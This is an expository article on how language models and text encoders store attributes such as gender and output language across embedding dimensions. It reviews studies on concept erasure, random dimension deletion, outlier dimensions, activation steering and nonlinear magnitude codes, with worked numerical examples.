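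The count also depends on how the researcher codes the labels. Suppose a model stores three periods, numbered −1, 0 and 1, as (*t*, *t*²), where *t* is the period's number. If the researcher treats the periods as three categories, their means are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so erasing them takes two directions. If the researcher instead predicts *t* as a number with linear regression, and all three periods are equally common, *t* covaries only with the first dimension. Removing that dimension is enough to prevent the regression from predicting *t*, although the second dimension still separates the middle period from the other two.

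### A dominant direction and a remainder

Even a yes/no attribute can need more than one direction if it works differently in different parts of the data. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) studied English, French and Spanish biographies in multilingual BERT. A gender classifier trained on French was right for 98.1% of English biographies, almost as many as one trained on English (99.3%). Removing gender did not transfer as well. A hundred INLP steps fitted to English reduced accuracy on English to the majority baseline of 53.7%, but steps fitted to French left it at 97.6%.

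The first INLP gender directions for English and French had a cosine similarity of 0.777, the second 0.597 and the third 0.453. Over all pairs of the first 100 directions, the average absolute similarity was 0.037, only slightly above the 0.029 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions. Gonen and colleagues concluded that the languages share a few dominant gender directions and that each also has many of its own.

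The claim of "many" directions is doubtful, because INLP's later directions depend heavily on noise, but the languages do seem to differ in how they encode gender. If gender shifted English and French embeddings in the same direction, any projection that made the English means equal would also make the French means equal. But after INLP was fitted on English to remove gender, a classifier still got 95.1% of French biographies right. INLP makes the means only approximately equal, so mean projection would give a cleaner test. Even if each language has its own gender direction, removing three directions, one per language, would erase gender linearly from all three.

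In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) took the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" in three sets of static word embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText) and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which these differences vary most. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation, and the first ten together accounted for more than 93%.

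Removing the first component reduced direct bias, the average size of neutral words' projections onto the gender direction, to nearly zero. This is expected if the first component serves as the gender direction, since removing it then removes exactly what direct bias measures. Associative bias fell more slowly as the researchers removed more components, and sometimes rose. They measured it with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two groups of words, such as career and family words, are to male and female words.

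Kresin and colleagues infer that associative bias is spread over many dimensions. Their result may partly be due to PCA on word pairs finding the wrong direction. In the 2022 RLACE study, removing the first PCA component lowered GloVe's WEAT score for mathematics and art only from 1.57 to 1.56, while removing the single RLACE direction lowered it to 0.80. Much of the associative bias in that test therefore lay along a single direction that PCA did not find.

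In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), An, Baumler and colleagues applied the same kind of PCA to four language models, using nine pairs of gendered words. They then tested whether the first component alone could predict the usual gender of 470 first names.

| Model | Variation in the first component | Accuracy with the full embedding | With the first component | With a random direction |
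|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 39.2% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.9% | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

The first component alone predicted gender from names about as well as the full embedding, or better, in every model except Mistral. But the classifiers were trained on only about 330 names, too few to make good use of thousands of dimensions, so the full embedding may contain more gender information than these accuracies suggest. The test also doesn't show how much gender information would remain if the first component were removed.

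The answer can also differ between layers. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measured how easily a probe could learn gender from each layer of several BERT-type models. Gender became harder to read through most of the network but was easiest to read in the last layer. Some debiasing methods made a model's outputs less biased while increasing the gender information inside it. Erasing an attribute from one layer may therefore not be enough. *LEACE* erases the attribute from every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have changed.

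### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even when the classes have equal means, a nonlinear classifier can still use other differences between them, such as how widely their values vary. On the GloVe gender data, a small neural network was still right 85.0% of the time after 35 INLP steps and 81.6% after one mean projection. In the RLACE study, nonlinear classifiers stayed above 90% accuracy.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP by training a neural network as the probe and using its gradient to move each embedding to where the probe can no longer distinguish the classes. Different embeddings move in different directions, so the method does not give a count of directions. Other nonlinear probes may also still recover the attribute. *LEACE* notes that erasers built for one type of nonlinear classifier have worked poorly against others, and conjectures that blocking all of them without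 destroying other information is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

A linear probe can also fail on a whole dataset but succeed on part of it. Suppose women score 1 higher than men on some dimension among nurses and 1 lower among surgeons. With equal numbers in each group, the overall averages for women and men are the same, but a threshold chosen for nurses alone can still predict gender. To handle this, the 2020 INLP study trained each classifier on one randomly chosen profession, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues calculated a separate mean projection for each of 28 professions. Erasing gender within every profession could therefore take up to 28 directions, even though one is enough for the dataset as a whole.

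## What deleting or altering dimensions shows

Removing a direction can erase an attribute without showing which stored dimensions encode it. Deleting stored dimensions tests this more directly, and can show whether a set of dimensions is sufficient or necessary for the attribute. The set is sufficient if a probe can predict the attribute from that set alone, and necessary if no probe can predict it from the remaining dimensions.

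If reading the attribute means classifying every word correctly as singular or plural, the small codes for singular words (*n* = −1) and plural words (*n* = 1) give an example of each combination.

| | Necessary | Not necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Dimension 1 of the concentrated code (*n*, *a*, *b*, *c*) | Dimension 1 of the duplicated code (*n*, *n*, *a*, *b*) |
| Not sufficient | Any one dimension of the mixed code, which needs all four | Dimension 2 of the concentrated code |

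In the duplicated code, any set of dimensions that includes a copy of *n* is sufficient. That covers 12 of the 15 possible sets, but no single dimension is necessary. This contrast grows with more copies. If 384 of an embedding's 768 dimensions were copies of *n*, any one of them would be sufficient, but no set of fewer than 384 dimensions would be necessary.

In real embeddings both properties are matters of degree, so researchers measure how far accuracy falls. To test necessity, they also have to train a new probe on the remaining dimensions. The old probe may fail only because its weights relied on the missing ones, as happened when Dalvi and colleagues set neurons to zero.

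### Removing half of an embedding at random

In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six text encoders, which are models that represent a whole text with one embedding. They used 14 retrieval tasks, which require ranking documents by their relevance to a query, and 12 classification tasks, such as predicting the sentiment of a review. They removed different shares of the dimensions at random, using ten random sets for each share, and also removed dimensions from the end of the embedding. In a separate experiment, they deleted each dimension on its own.

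| Encoder | Dimensions | Retrieval score kept after random halving | Classification score kept | Single deletions that raised retrieval | Single deletions that raised classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7% | 96.6% | 595 | 246 |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3% | 95.4% | 498 | 398 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9% | 97.7% | 308 | 430 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6% | 98.2% | 2,652 | 1,932 |
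| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6% | 97.4% | 117 | 182 |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9% | 97.8% | 204 | 277 |

Removing half of the dimensions lowered the score by less than 10% in every case except Contriever on retrieval. The ten random sets gave similar results. E5-Mistral kept 90% of its retrieval score without the last 90% of its dimensions.

A small drop in accuracy after deleting dimensions does not show that information is spread evenly across the embedding. In the invented embedding A, which spreads an attribute over all 768 dimensions, a probe would still be right for 99.8% of inputs with a random half of the dimensions deleted. In B, which confines the attribute to ten dimensions, the same deletion would leave about five of the ten, and accuracy would still average 99.4%.

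Removing more dimensions would distinguish A from B. With only 77 dimensions left, a probe on A would be right for about 91% of inputs, whichever dimensions remained. In B, about a third of the random sets would contain no informative dimension, so a probe on them would be right for only 50% of inputs. On the other sets, it would be right for 91% or more. Comparing accuracy across random sets can therefore reveal localisation that isn't visible in the average loss.

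### Why the loss is so small

Takeshita and colleagues tested three possible explanations. The first is anisotropy: the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and so use little of the available space. The second is that many dimensions are correlated, so the remaining ones can compensate for those removed. The third is that a few outlier dimensions, with unusually large values, account for most of the embeddings' performance.

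To test the first two explanations, they trained BERT and T5, another early language model, to produce text embeddings, saving copies of each model during training. Training made the embeddings more evenly spread and the dimensions less correlated, so under these explanations halving the embeddings should have reduced performance more. However, the share of performance that survived halving hardly changed. Across T5's saved copies, this share correlated only weakly with the two measures of anisotropy and the one measure of correlation between dimensions (0.36, −0.47 and 0.45), though in the directions the explanations predict. In BERT, all three correlations had the opposite sign.

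This is weak evidence against the two explanations, because training changed these properties so little. The average correlation between BERT's dimensions stayed between roughly 0.069 and 0.071. Larger differences might still matter.

A more direct test removed the outlier dimensions. Five of the encoders had between one and five of them, and removing them hurt performance no more than removing the same number of other dimensions. E5-Mistral had 32, and removing them helped. Its retrieval score, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.651 without them and 0.626 without 32 others.

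Sampling may explain much of the robustness without any of these properties. Retrieval systems usually rank documents by the similarity between two embeddings, a sum of one product per dimension. A random half of the products estimates the whole sum, much as a poll of half the voters estimates an election result. If 1,024-dimensional embeddings have length 1 and coordinates of similar size, removing a random half of the dimensions typically changes a similarity by about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. The removal is likely to change the order of two documents only if their similarities to the query differ by about that much or less.

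### Deleting one dimension at a time

Takeshita and colleagues argue instead that embeddings contain many harmful dimensions, and that random removal lowers the score only slightly because it takes out harmful and helpful ones together. They base this on the many single deletions that raised the score. For E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 deletions improved classification.

However, all of E5-large's classification scores after single deletions lay between about 0.7140 and 0.7146. Chance could produce differences of this size. Suppose a test has 50,000 texts and deleting a dimension switches 200 of the classifier's answers between right and wrong. If each switch is equally likely to help or hurt, accuracy will typically move by √200/50,000, or about 0.0003, even if the dimension is useless. Deleting useless dimensions would raise the score about half the time, so 430 rises in 1,024 deletions are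 not evidence that those dimensions harm classification.

Each deletion is also compared with the same baseline, the score of the full embedding. If that score is slightly low by chance, most deletions will seem to help. This may partly explain why 595 of MPNet's 768 deletions improved retrieval but only 246 improved classification.

Takeshita and colleagues found that many dimensions seemed harmful on several retrieval datasets. In MPNet, more than 20% of the dimensions seemed harmful on five of the 13 datasets. A similar share, 22%, would seem harmful on exactly five if each dimension independently had a 40% chance of seeming harmful on each dataset. No dimension seemed harmful on all 13, as chance would also predict.

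Deleting one dimension at a time is too insensitive a test to explain the effect of removing half the embedding. Removing a random half of E5-large's dimensions lowers its classification score by about 0.016, an average of 0.00003 for each of the 512 dimensions removed. Chance could change the score by ten times that average in a single deletion. The loss from removing half the dimensions can also be small when none of them are harmful. Every dimension of embedding A is helpful, yet removing half of them barely reduces performance.

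Takeshita and colleagues got better evidence by removing many of the apparently harmful dimensions together. Sentence-T5's retrieval score rose above its original level, and Contriever's fell more slowly than when they removed the last dimensions. When they removed only the apparently helpful dimensions, both scores fell quickly. But they don't mention testing the selected dimensions on separate data, so selection may have exaggerated both effects.

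E5-Mistral probably has a few dimensions that harm retrieval. Removing its 32 outlier dimensions gave a retrieval score about 0.025 higher than removing 32 others, and the scores from removing different sets of 32 other dimensions had a standard deviation of only 0.0006.

### Eight dimensions out of 3,584

Some embeddings can lose far more than half of their dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, tested encoders that receive an instruction along with each text. The table shows the average scores for one of these encoders, gte-Qwen2.

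| Dimensions kept | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 3,584 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, first dimensions | 76.34 | 85.73 | 87.16 | 86.85 | 87.14 | 87.15 |
| Classification, random dimensions | 72.87 | 85.42 | 86.79 | 86.79 | 87.00 | – |
| Retrieval, first dimensions | 0.39 | 4.78 | 41.43 | 62.17 | 67.64 | 69.22 |

Eight dimensions are almost enough for classification, and a random eight do nearly as well as the first eight. The embedding could be divided into 448 separate sets of eight, many of which would probably work, so the information needed for classification is highly redundant. Retrieval, however, fails almost completely with eight dimensions.

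The instructions help explain the difference. Before computing the embedding of a film review, the model receives an instruction to classify the review's sentiment. The result therefore does not show that sentiment would be equally redundant in an embedding made for general use. E5-large, which doesn't receive such instructions, steadily lost classification performance as Tsukagoshi and Sasano removed dimensions.

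Tsukagoshi and Sasano also found that gte-Qwen2's embeddings of the same Wikipedia texts were much more anisotropic with classification instructions than with retrieval instructions. The embeddings scored 0.005 and 0.078 respectively, on a scale where 1 means equal variation in every direction. This difference is far larger than the one Takeshita and colleagues' training produced. Robustness also differed greatly between the two kinds of task, but anisotropy may not be the cause, because the tasks also require different amounts of information.

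Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, went further by also storing each number with fewer bits. After a change of axes and compression to 0.01% of the original storage, at most 11 bits per text, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its retrieval score. Eleven bits can distinguish at most 2,048 texts, which is enough to separate positive reviews from negative ones but far too few to find one document in a large collection.

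### Matryoshka embeddings

Some developers train encoders so that users can shorten the embeddings. Matryoshka Representation Learning, named after Russian nesting dolls, does this by adding up the training loss for several lengths:

total loss = Σₘ *c*ₘ · ℓ(first *m* dimensions)

Here ℓ is the loss when the model may use only the first *m* dimensions, and *c*ₘ is the weight given to that loss. If *m* takes the values 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768, the first 64 dimensions affect all five losses, while the last 256 affect only one. Training therefore favours putting the most useful information in the earliest dimensions.

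In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained five language models as text encoders, each with and without Matryoshka representation learning (MRL). When they cut off the last dimensions, the ordinary encoders usually did better until about 80% of the embedding was gone. After that, the Matryoshka encoders did better, by a growing margin. The first dimensions of the Matryoshka encoders also varied much more between texts than those of the ordinary encoders.

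The first 64 dimensions of a Matryoshka embedding are specially trained as a set, so a probe that can recover an attribute from them might not be able to recover it from 64 random dimensions. Comparing probe accuracy on the two sets shows how much the result depends on the order of the dimensions.

### Robust tasks and fragile attributes

Deleting half of an embedding's dimensions can erase many attributes and still leave performance on a task fairly good. Suppose each of 100 dimensions stores a separate attribute, unrelated to the others, and a task depends on the sum of all 100. If we delete a random 50, the sum of the rest still has a correlation of √(50/100), or 0.71, with the original sum, even though 50 attributes are completely lost.

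The loss of a rare attribute is especially easy to miss because it barely affects overall accuracy, and losing an attribute that the task does not require might not change the score. To learn how an embedding stores an attribute, researchers have to test that attribute before and after deleting dimensions.

Different tasks can also give opposite impressions of the same model. Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed half of the dimensions in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the models choose each token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 76.4% to about 1%, and Qwen's from 76.6% to between 1% and 5%. One reason may be that solving a problem takes many tokens. A model that chose each token correctly 99% of the time would get 100 in a row right only 37% of the time.

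With either half of the dimensions missing, both models scored exactly 50.07% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. That was more than 96% of their original scores, but a model can get 50.07% by never giving an answer, because that share of the test questions has no answer in the text. The models may therefore have completely lost the ability to find answers.

### Outlier dimensions

"Outlier" can also mean a dimension whose values vary unusually widely. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) tested whether the highest-variance dimension alone was enough for a task. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of five yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and then looked for the best threshold on that dimension for separating the two answers.

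Averaged over the tasks, GPT-2's accuracy fell only from 81.9% with the whole embedding to 79.7% with the single dimension. BERT's fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, and RoBERTa's from 88.2% to 71.2%. But some single dimensions worked well in BERT too. On a task that involves judging whether a sentence answers a question, using only BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension reduced accuracy by just 0.56% of the full accuracy, whereas using only its largest reduced it by more than 22%.

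The further training adapts the whole network to one yes/no decision, so the answer can become a main source of variation in many dimensions. Rudman and colleagues found that dimensions with higher variance usually predicted the answer better, and that several were often good enough on their own. This shows that a single dimension can be enough after such training, but not that the largest outlier is necessary, or that an ordinary language model encodes the attribute there.

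Some of the small losses are also larger than they look. On one task, GPT-2 scored 61.6% with the full embedding and 59.7% with one dimension, which Rudman and colleagues count as a 3% loss. As a share of the accuracy above the 50% chance level, the loss is 16%.

More recent work suggests that outliers in ordinary language models have a different role. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied last-layer dimensions that have extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Pythia-12b has 36 of them among 5,120 dimensions. Zeroing them reduced its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random dimensions changed it by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy was 4.7% when only the 36 outliers were kept, compared with less than 0.1% for 36 random dimensions.

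Pythia's predictions thus depend partly on the outliers, but the outliers alone are far from enough. With only the outliers, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts and produced 195 different tokens in total. Without them, it produced 11,116 different tokens, compared with 7,504 when all dimensions were intact. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers make common words more likely and that the other dimensions counteract them when a rarer word fits. Not every model depends on its outliers this much. In Gemma-9b, zeroing them reduced accuracy only from 48.4% to 48.0%.

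The random control matches the number of dimensions but not the size of the change. Zeroing 36 dimensions with values around 10 moves an embedding by 60 (10 × √36), while zeroing 36 with values around 1 moves it by 6. The imbalance can be greater in other layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B are 30 to 40. The bias towards common words makes it less likely that a general disturbance explains Macocco and colleagues' results, but a control with equally large changes would test this directly.

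Zeroing an outlier dimension also removes its constant part. If the dimension's value is always near 10, it boosts the same words by about the same amount whatever the input, and only the variation around 10 can distinguish inputs. Replacing each value with the dimension's average would keep the boost and remove the variation, which would show which of the two the model needs.

A dimension with nearly the same value for every text matters much less in an encoder used to compare embeddings, because it adds nearly the same amount to every similarity score and so hardly changes the ranking. This may be why removing the outliers made no difference in five of Takeshita and colleagues' six encoders.

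### From encoded to used information

Even if a set of dimensions is sufficient and necessary for a probe to predict an attribute, the model may not use that attribute. A layer can contain information that never affects the model's output. To test whether the model uses the attribute, researchers alter the dimensions while the model is running and see how the output changes.

Suppose a dimension averages 9 for singular words and 11 for plural ones. There are three common ways to alter it:

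- **Zeroing** sets every value to 0. This removes the difference between singular and plural, but 0 is far below any normal value. If later layers treat low values as singular, they may treat every word as extremely singular.
- **Mean replacement** sets every value to 10. This also removes the difference and keeps the value at a normal size, although few real words may have a value of exactly 10.
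- **Swapping** gives a singular word the value from a plural one, such as 11. If the model then produces a plural form, the dimension helps to control number.

Swapping uses realistic values but can create unrealistic combinations. If a second dimension is a copy of the first, swapping only one can give a pair such as (11, 9), which no real word has. The model's response to such a pair may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Swapping both would avoid this, but the researcher first has to find them.

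Antverg and Belinkov tried two kinds of alteration on the top *k* neurons in their linear, Gaussian and difference-in-means rankings for multilingual BERT. An alteration succeeded if it changed the attribute but kept the same basic word, as when "makes" becomes "made". If "makes" became "prepared", the alteration had damaged other information.

Zeroing neurons did not work. In most cases, 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons in a layer could be zeroed without changing the output. Once 600 to 700 were zeroed, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation. Neurons at the bottom of a ranking sometimes had more of the desired effect than those at the top.

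The other method moved each selected neuron from the average for one value of the attribute towards the average for another:

new value = old value + α × (average for the new attribute value − average for the old one)

The multiplier α was largest for the top-ranked neuron and fell to zero for the *k*th. For gender in Spanish, moving the top 50 neurons by difference in means in the second layer changed the gender but kept the word in 37% of cases. The total error rate, which includes these cases, was 49%, so about a quarter of the errors were not the intended change. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced no successful changes and an error rate of 1%.

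The Gaussian ranking was the best of the three for probing with small sets of dimensions but usually the worst for interventions. Difference in means was usually worse than the other two for probing but was the most effective for interventions. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same.

Ranking by difference in means does better partly because of how the intervention works. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between the averages, and this ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences, so it makes larger changes than the other rankings with the same number of neurons. Neurons at the bottom of the ranking hardly move, so their lack of effect is unsurprising. Giving every set the same total shift would make the comparison fairer.

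The shifts were also unnaturally large. The researchers chose a maximum multiplier of 8, which in the example would move a top-ranked neuron from 9 to 25, while the average for plural words is 11. The results show that the model responds to these neurons, but they are weaker evidence that it relies on them for ordinary text.

A convincing intervention therefore needs several controls. Altering random sets of dimensions shows whether the selected ones have a distinctive effect, and making equally large changes in other directions shows whether the size of the change alone explains the result. Moving the embedding the same distance along the direction of an unrelated attribute is a stricter test, because the model also uses that direction. Researchers should also check that the model keeps its other abilities.

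### Switching the language of a model's output

Output language is a good attribute for such tests because it is easy to measure and should be separable from meaning. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) tests it in the stored dimensions. For each target language, the method selects the 400 dimensions whose average values differ most, either between the target language and English in the final layer, or between an intermediate layer and the final layer using text in the target language alone. It then overwrites those dimensions at one layer with a scaled version of the target language's average values.

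Overwriting some of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 2 7B produced output in the right language in more than 90% of cases, averaged over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The prompts were requests to translate from English, with no target language named. Overwriting 50 dimensions, about 1% of the total, gave a combined score for language and translation quality that was 86% of the score from overwriting 400.

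Different sets of 400 dimensions can work, however. The sets chosen by the two selection methods shared only 44.6% of their dimensions, yet succeeded in 91.1% and 92.6% of cases. Sets of 50 shared 77.6%, so there may be a more stable core. The sets for different languages also overlapped. Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400 dimensions, and French and Japanese shared 88, compared with about 39 for two random sets.

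*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* does not report a comparison with altering 400 random dimensions or with equally large changes elsewhere. Altering the dimensions also weakened other abilities. On a question-answering test, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 51.1 in English to about 20 in the other languages. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the model had to translate answers that appeared in the text only in English.

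In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) included more of the necessary controls but intervened on a direction rather than a set of stored dimensions. For each layer, Srivastav chose the PCA direction that best separated two languages, then shifted the model's activations along it by a multiple of the average gap between the languages.

In Qwen 3.5-2B, a shift of five times the gap at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost none to 99.4%. An equally large shift in a random direction raised it to 2.7%. Shifting in the reverse direction cut the share from 89% to 0.1%, while a random shift left it at 86.6%. The size of the shift therefore can't explain the change in language. Srivastav did not compare the language direction with that of an unrelated attribute, which would be a stricter test because a random shift is spread thinly over thousands of directions.

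Shifts smaller than five times the normal gap can also work. In the same model, shifting the activations at layer 20 by exactly one gap turned Spanish output into Chinese, with little repetition. This is better evidence about how the model normally operates because it moves the activations only as far as the languages usually differ.

Srivastav also tested whether the model could still answer 200 school science questions:

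| Condition | Correct answers | Answers in a valid format | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 85.5% | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| Moderate shift | 80.5% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Strong shift | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the loss from the moderate shift came from badly formatted answers. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, although the questions that got valid answers may have been easier. The strong shift did better on output language alone, producing Chinese every time, but the model could no longer give usable answers.

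The direction was much less clearly necessary. Srivastav applied mean replacement to it, setting each activation's position along the direction to the average. Doing this in the early and middle layers left the output about 89% Chinese, but doing it in the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets the drop as a fallback to English rather than proof that the model needs this one direction, and concludes that the direction is probably part of a broader representation of language.

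Neither experiment shows how few stored dimensions are enough to control the language. A more direct test would keep only the 50 largest coordinates of Srivastav's direction, scale them up to keep the total shift the same, and compare the effect with that of 50 random coordinates scaled the same way. If the 50 largest switched the language as reliably as the full direction and left other abilities intact, a small set of dimensions would be enough to control it. Mean replacement in those 50 dimensions would then test whether they are also necessary.

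## Encodings that single-dimension tests miss or misread

Selecting dimensions by their individual scores relies on two assumptions that can each be wrong: that a dimension unrelated to the attribute adds nothing, and that a dimension with a high score encodes the attribute.

### Dimensions that help only in combination

Suppose one dimension of a sentence embedding stores the grammatical number of the subject and another stores that of the verb. The attribute is whether the subject and verb disagree, as in "the dogs barks".

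| Subject | Verb | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Product | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | −1 | −1 | 1 | no |
| singular | plural | −1 | 1 | −1 | yes |
| plural | singular | 1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| plural | plural | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Suppose two words must agree in number, and each has a dimension that is +1 when the word is plural and −1 when it is singular. An agreement error is then an exclusive-or of the two dimensions, because it occurs when exactly one word is plural. If the four combinations are equally common, each dimension is positive for half of the sentences with errors and half of those without, so each scores exactly at chance. Logistic regression on both dimensions also learns nothing, because both classes average to (0, 0). The product of the two dimensions does identify every error, since it is negative only when the words disagree.

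An attribute encoded as the exclusive-or of two dimensions therefore looks absent. Greedy search doesn't help, because neither dimension improves the probe by itself. Researchers can add the product of every pair of dimensions to the probe, but 768 dimensions have 294,528 pairs. With 1,000 inputs, the best of that many unrelated products would correlate with the attribute at about 0.15 by chance, so researchers need to test the chosen product on new data. Even finding the right product doesn't show that the model itself has detected the error.

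Noise cancellation is easier to find. Suppose again that dimension 1 is *n* + *e*, grammatical number (−1 or 1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that dimension 2 is the noise *e* alone. Subtracting dimension 2 from dimension 1 leaves *n*. Dimension 2 also helps if it only partly matches the noise. If its correlation with *e* is ρ, a classifier using both dimensions is right for Φ(1/√(1 − ρ²)) of words, where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

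| Correlation with the noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 2 alone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both dimensions | 84.1% | 87.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

The per-dimension profile makes number look too localised here, because it shows one useful dimension when identifying number perfectly takes two. If dimension 1 were 0.1*n* + *e* instead, it would identify number correctly for only 54% of words, and number would look almost absent, although the two dimensions together would still identify it correctly for every word.

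Probe weights can mislead in the opposite way, by making an attribute look more distributed than it is. The best probe on the original pair gives the two dimensions weights of equal size, 1 and −1, so ranking dimensions by weight would suggest that both encode number.

A linear probe on the whole embedding finds this kind of code, given enough data. Researchers can identify which dimensions are involved by predicting each dimension from the others and scoring what is left over. Predicting dimension 1 from dimension 2 leaves *n*. The method fails for duplicated attributes because a copy of *n* elsewhere in the embedding would also predict *n*, leaving nothing to score.

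### Coding by magnitude

Rotating the agreement example by 45 degrees moves the correct sentences to (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0), and the sentences with errors to (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). This turns the exclusive-or into a magnitude code, in which the first dimension alone identifies errors. Its value is near zero for sentences with errors and far from zero, in either direction, for correct ones.

Ordinary scores miss attributes encoded in the magnitude of values, even within a single dimension. Suppose a dimension's values follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for inputs that have the attribute and 3 for the rest. An input with the attribute is equally likely to have a higher or lower value than an input without it, so the AUC is 0.5. If the values are squared first and low squares count as "yes", the AUC rises to 0.80. Nalagatla's sign-based method would miss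 the attribute because it discards the size of every value.

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* challenged people to find a code of this general kind. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, trained a small network to predict eight yes/no features of short texts, such as whether a text mentions a food or is phrased as a question. At one layer, seven features could be read along a direction each and one could not. In 2026, solvers identified the odd one out as "country". At that layer, which has 64 neurons, linear probes had AUCs of at least 0.995 for the other seven features. The results for "country" were very different:

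| What the test used | AUC for "country" |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on all 64 neurons | 0.487 |
| Length of the activation vector | 0.79 |
| Squares and products of eight principal components | 0.973 |
| Squared position along the "food" direction | 0.976 |
| Small neural network on all 64 neurons | 0.987 |

The network encoded both food and country along the food direction. Texts that mention a food are on the positive side, and the rest are on the negative side. Texts that mention a country are close to zero, while those that don't are far from zero on either side. Correlated labels can't explain this result, because all four combinations of food and country were about equally common in the test data.

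In a plane that also encodes sentiment, texts that mention a country lie near the centre. Moving the activations of other texts inward changed the network's answer for "country" in 82.1% of cases, and moving those of country texts outward changed it in 99.2%. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases or fewer. These results show that the network uses distance from the centre to detect country mentions, although it also uses a second direction.

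How localised "country" looks depends on the test. It seems absent when tested with a linear probe, but a nonlinear probe on seven neurons was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 96.7% for all 64. But ReLU sets 53 of the 64 neurons to zero for nearly every text, so the code occupies most of the neurons that vary.

This network was built as a puzzle, so it shows that such codes are possible but not that they are common. BlueDot says that most neural networks represent features linearly. Still, the example shows that an attribute can be present even when a linear probe scores at chance.

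Two inexpensive tests would catch a magnitude code:

- **Quadratic terms.** Give the probe the square of each dimension, and the products of pairs if there is enough data. Reducing the embedding to a few principal components first keeps the number of terms manageable, but can discard a code that lies in directions with little variance.
- **Binned mutual information.** Sort a dimension's values into equal groups and compare how common the attribute is in each. Suppose the shares in four groups, from lowest values to highest, are 10%, 90%, 90% and 10%. The AUC is 0.5, but knowing the group removes 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the attribute.

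Binning one dimension at a time still misses the exclusive-or, and it could miss a magnitude code on a direction that combines many neurons. A small neural network can detect more of these encodings, but it shows only that the attribute is present, not how the embedding encodes it.

One solver then trained a network in which three other features determined which pair of neurons encoded "country". A linear probe on the whole layer was right only 63.6% of the time, while a quadratic probe was right about 99% of the time. Two neurons were enough to encode the answer in any one text, but eight were needed across all texts. Averaging over the dataset makes a code like this look more distributed than it is, or absent.

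### When another attribute explains the score

A dimension can also score well for an attribute it doesn't encode. Suppose a dataset has 500 biographies of nurses, 90% of them women, and 500 of engineers, 90% of them men. One dimension encodes occupation and is positive for 90% of nurses and 10% of engineers, whatever their gender. Another encodes gender and is positive for 80% of women and 20% of men in both occupations. The table shows how well each dimension seems to identify women.

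| Data | Occupation dimension: women marked | Men marked | Balanced accuracy | Gender dimension: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 82% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Nurses only | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Engineers only | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Matched: 50 of each gender in each occupation | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the full data, the occupation dimension ranks higher for gender than the dimension that encodes gender. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this mistake, because the occupation dimension is related to gender in this dataset. Scoring each occupation separately (stratifying) or balancing the occupations (matching) does reveal it.

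Name frequency can cause the same problem. If the women in a dataset have rarer names on average than the men, a dimension that follows how often a name appears in text will seem to encode gender. Frequency is a number rather than a category, so researchers can sort names into frequency bands and compare women and men within each band.

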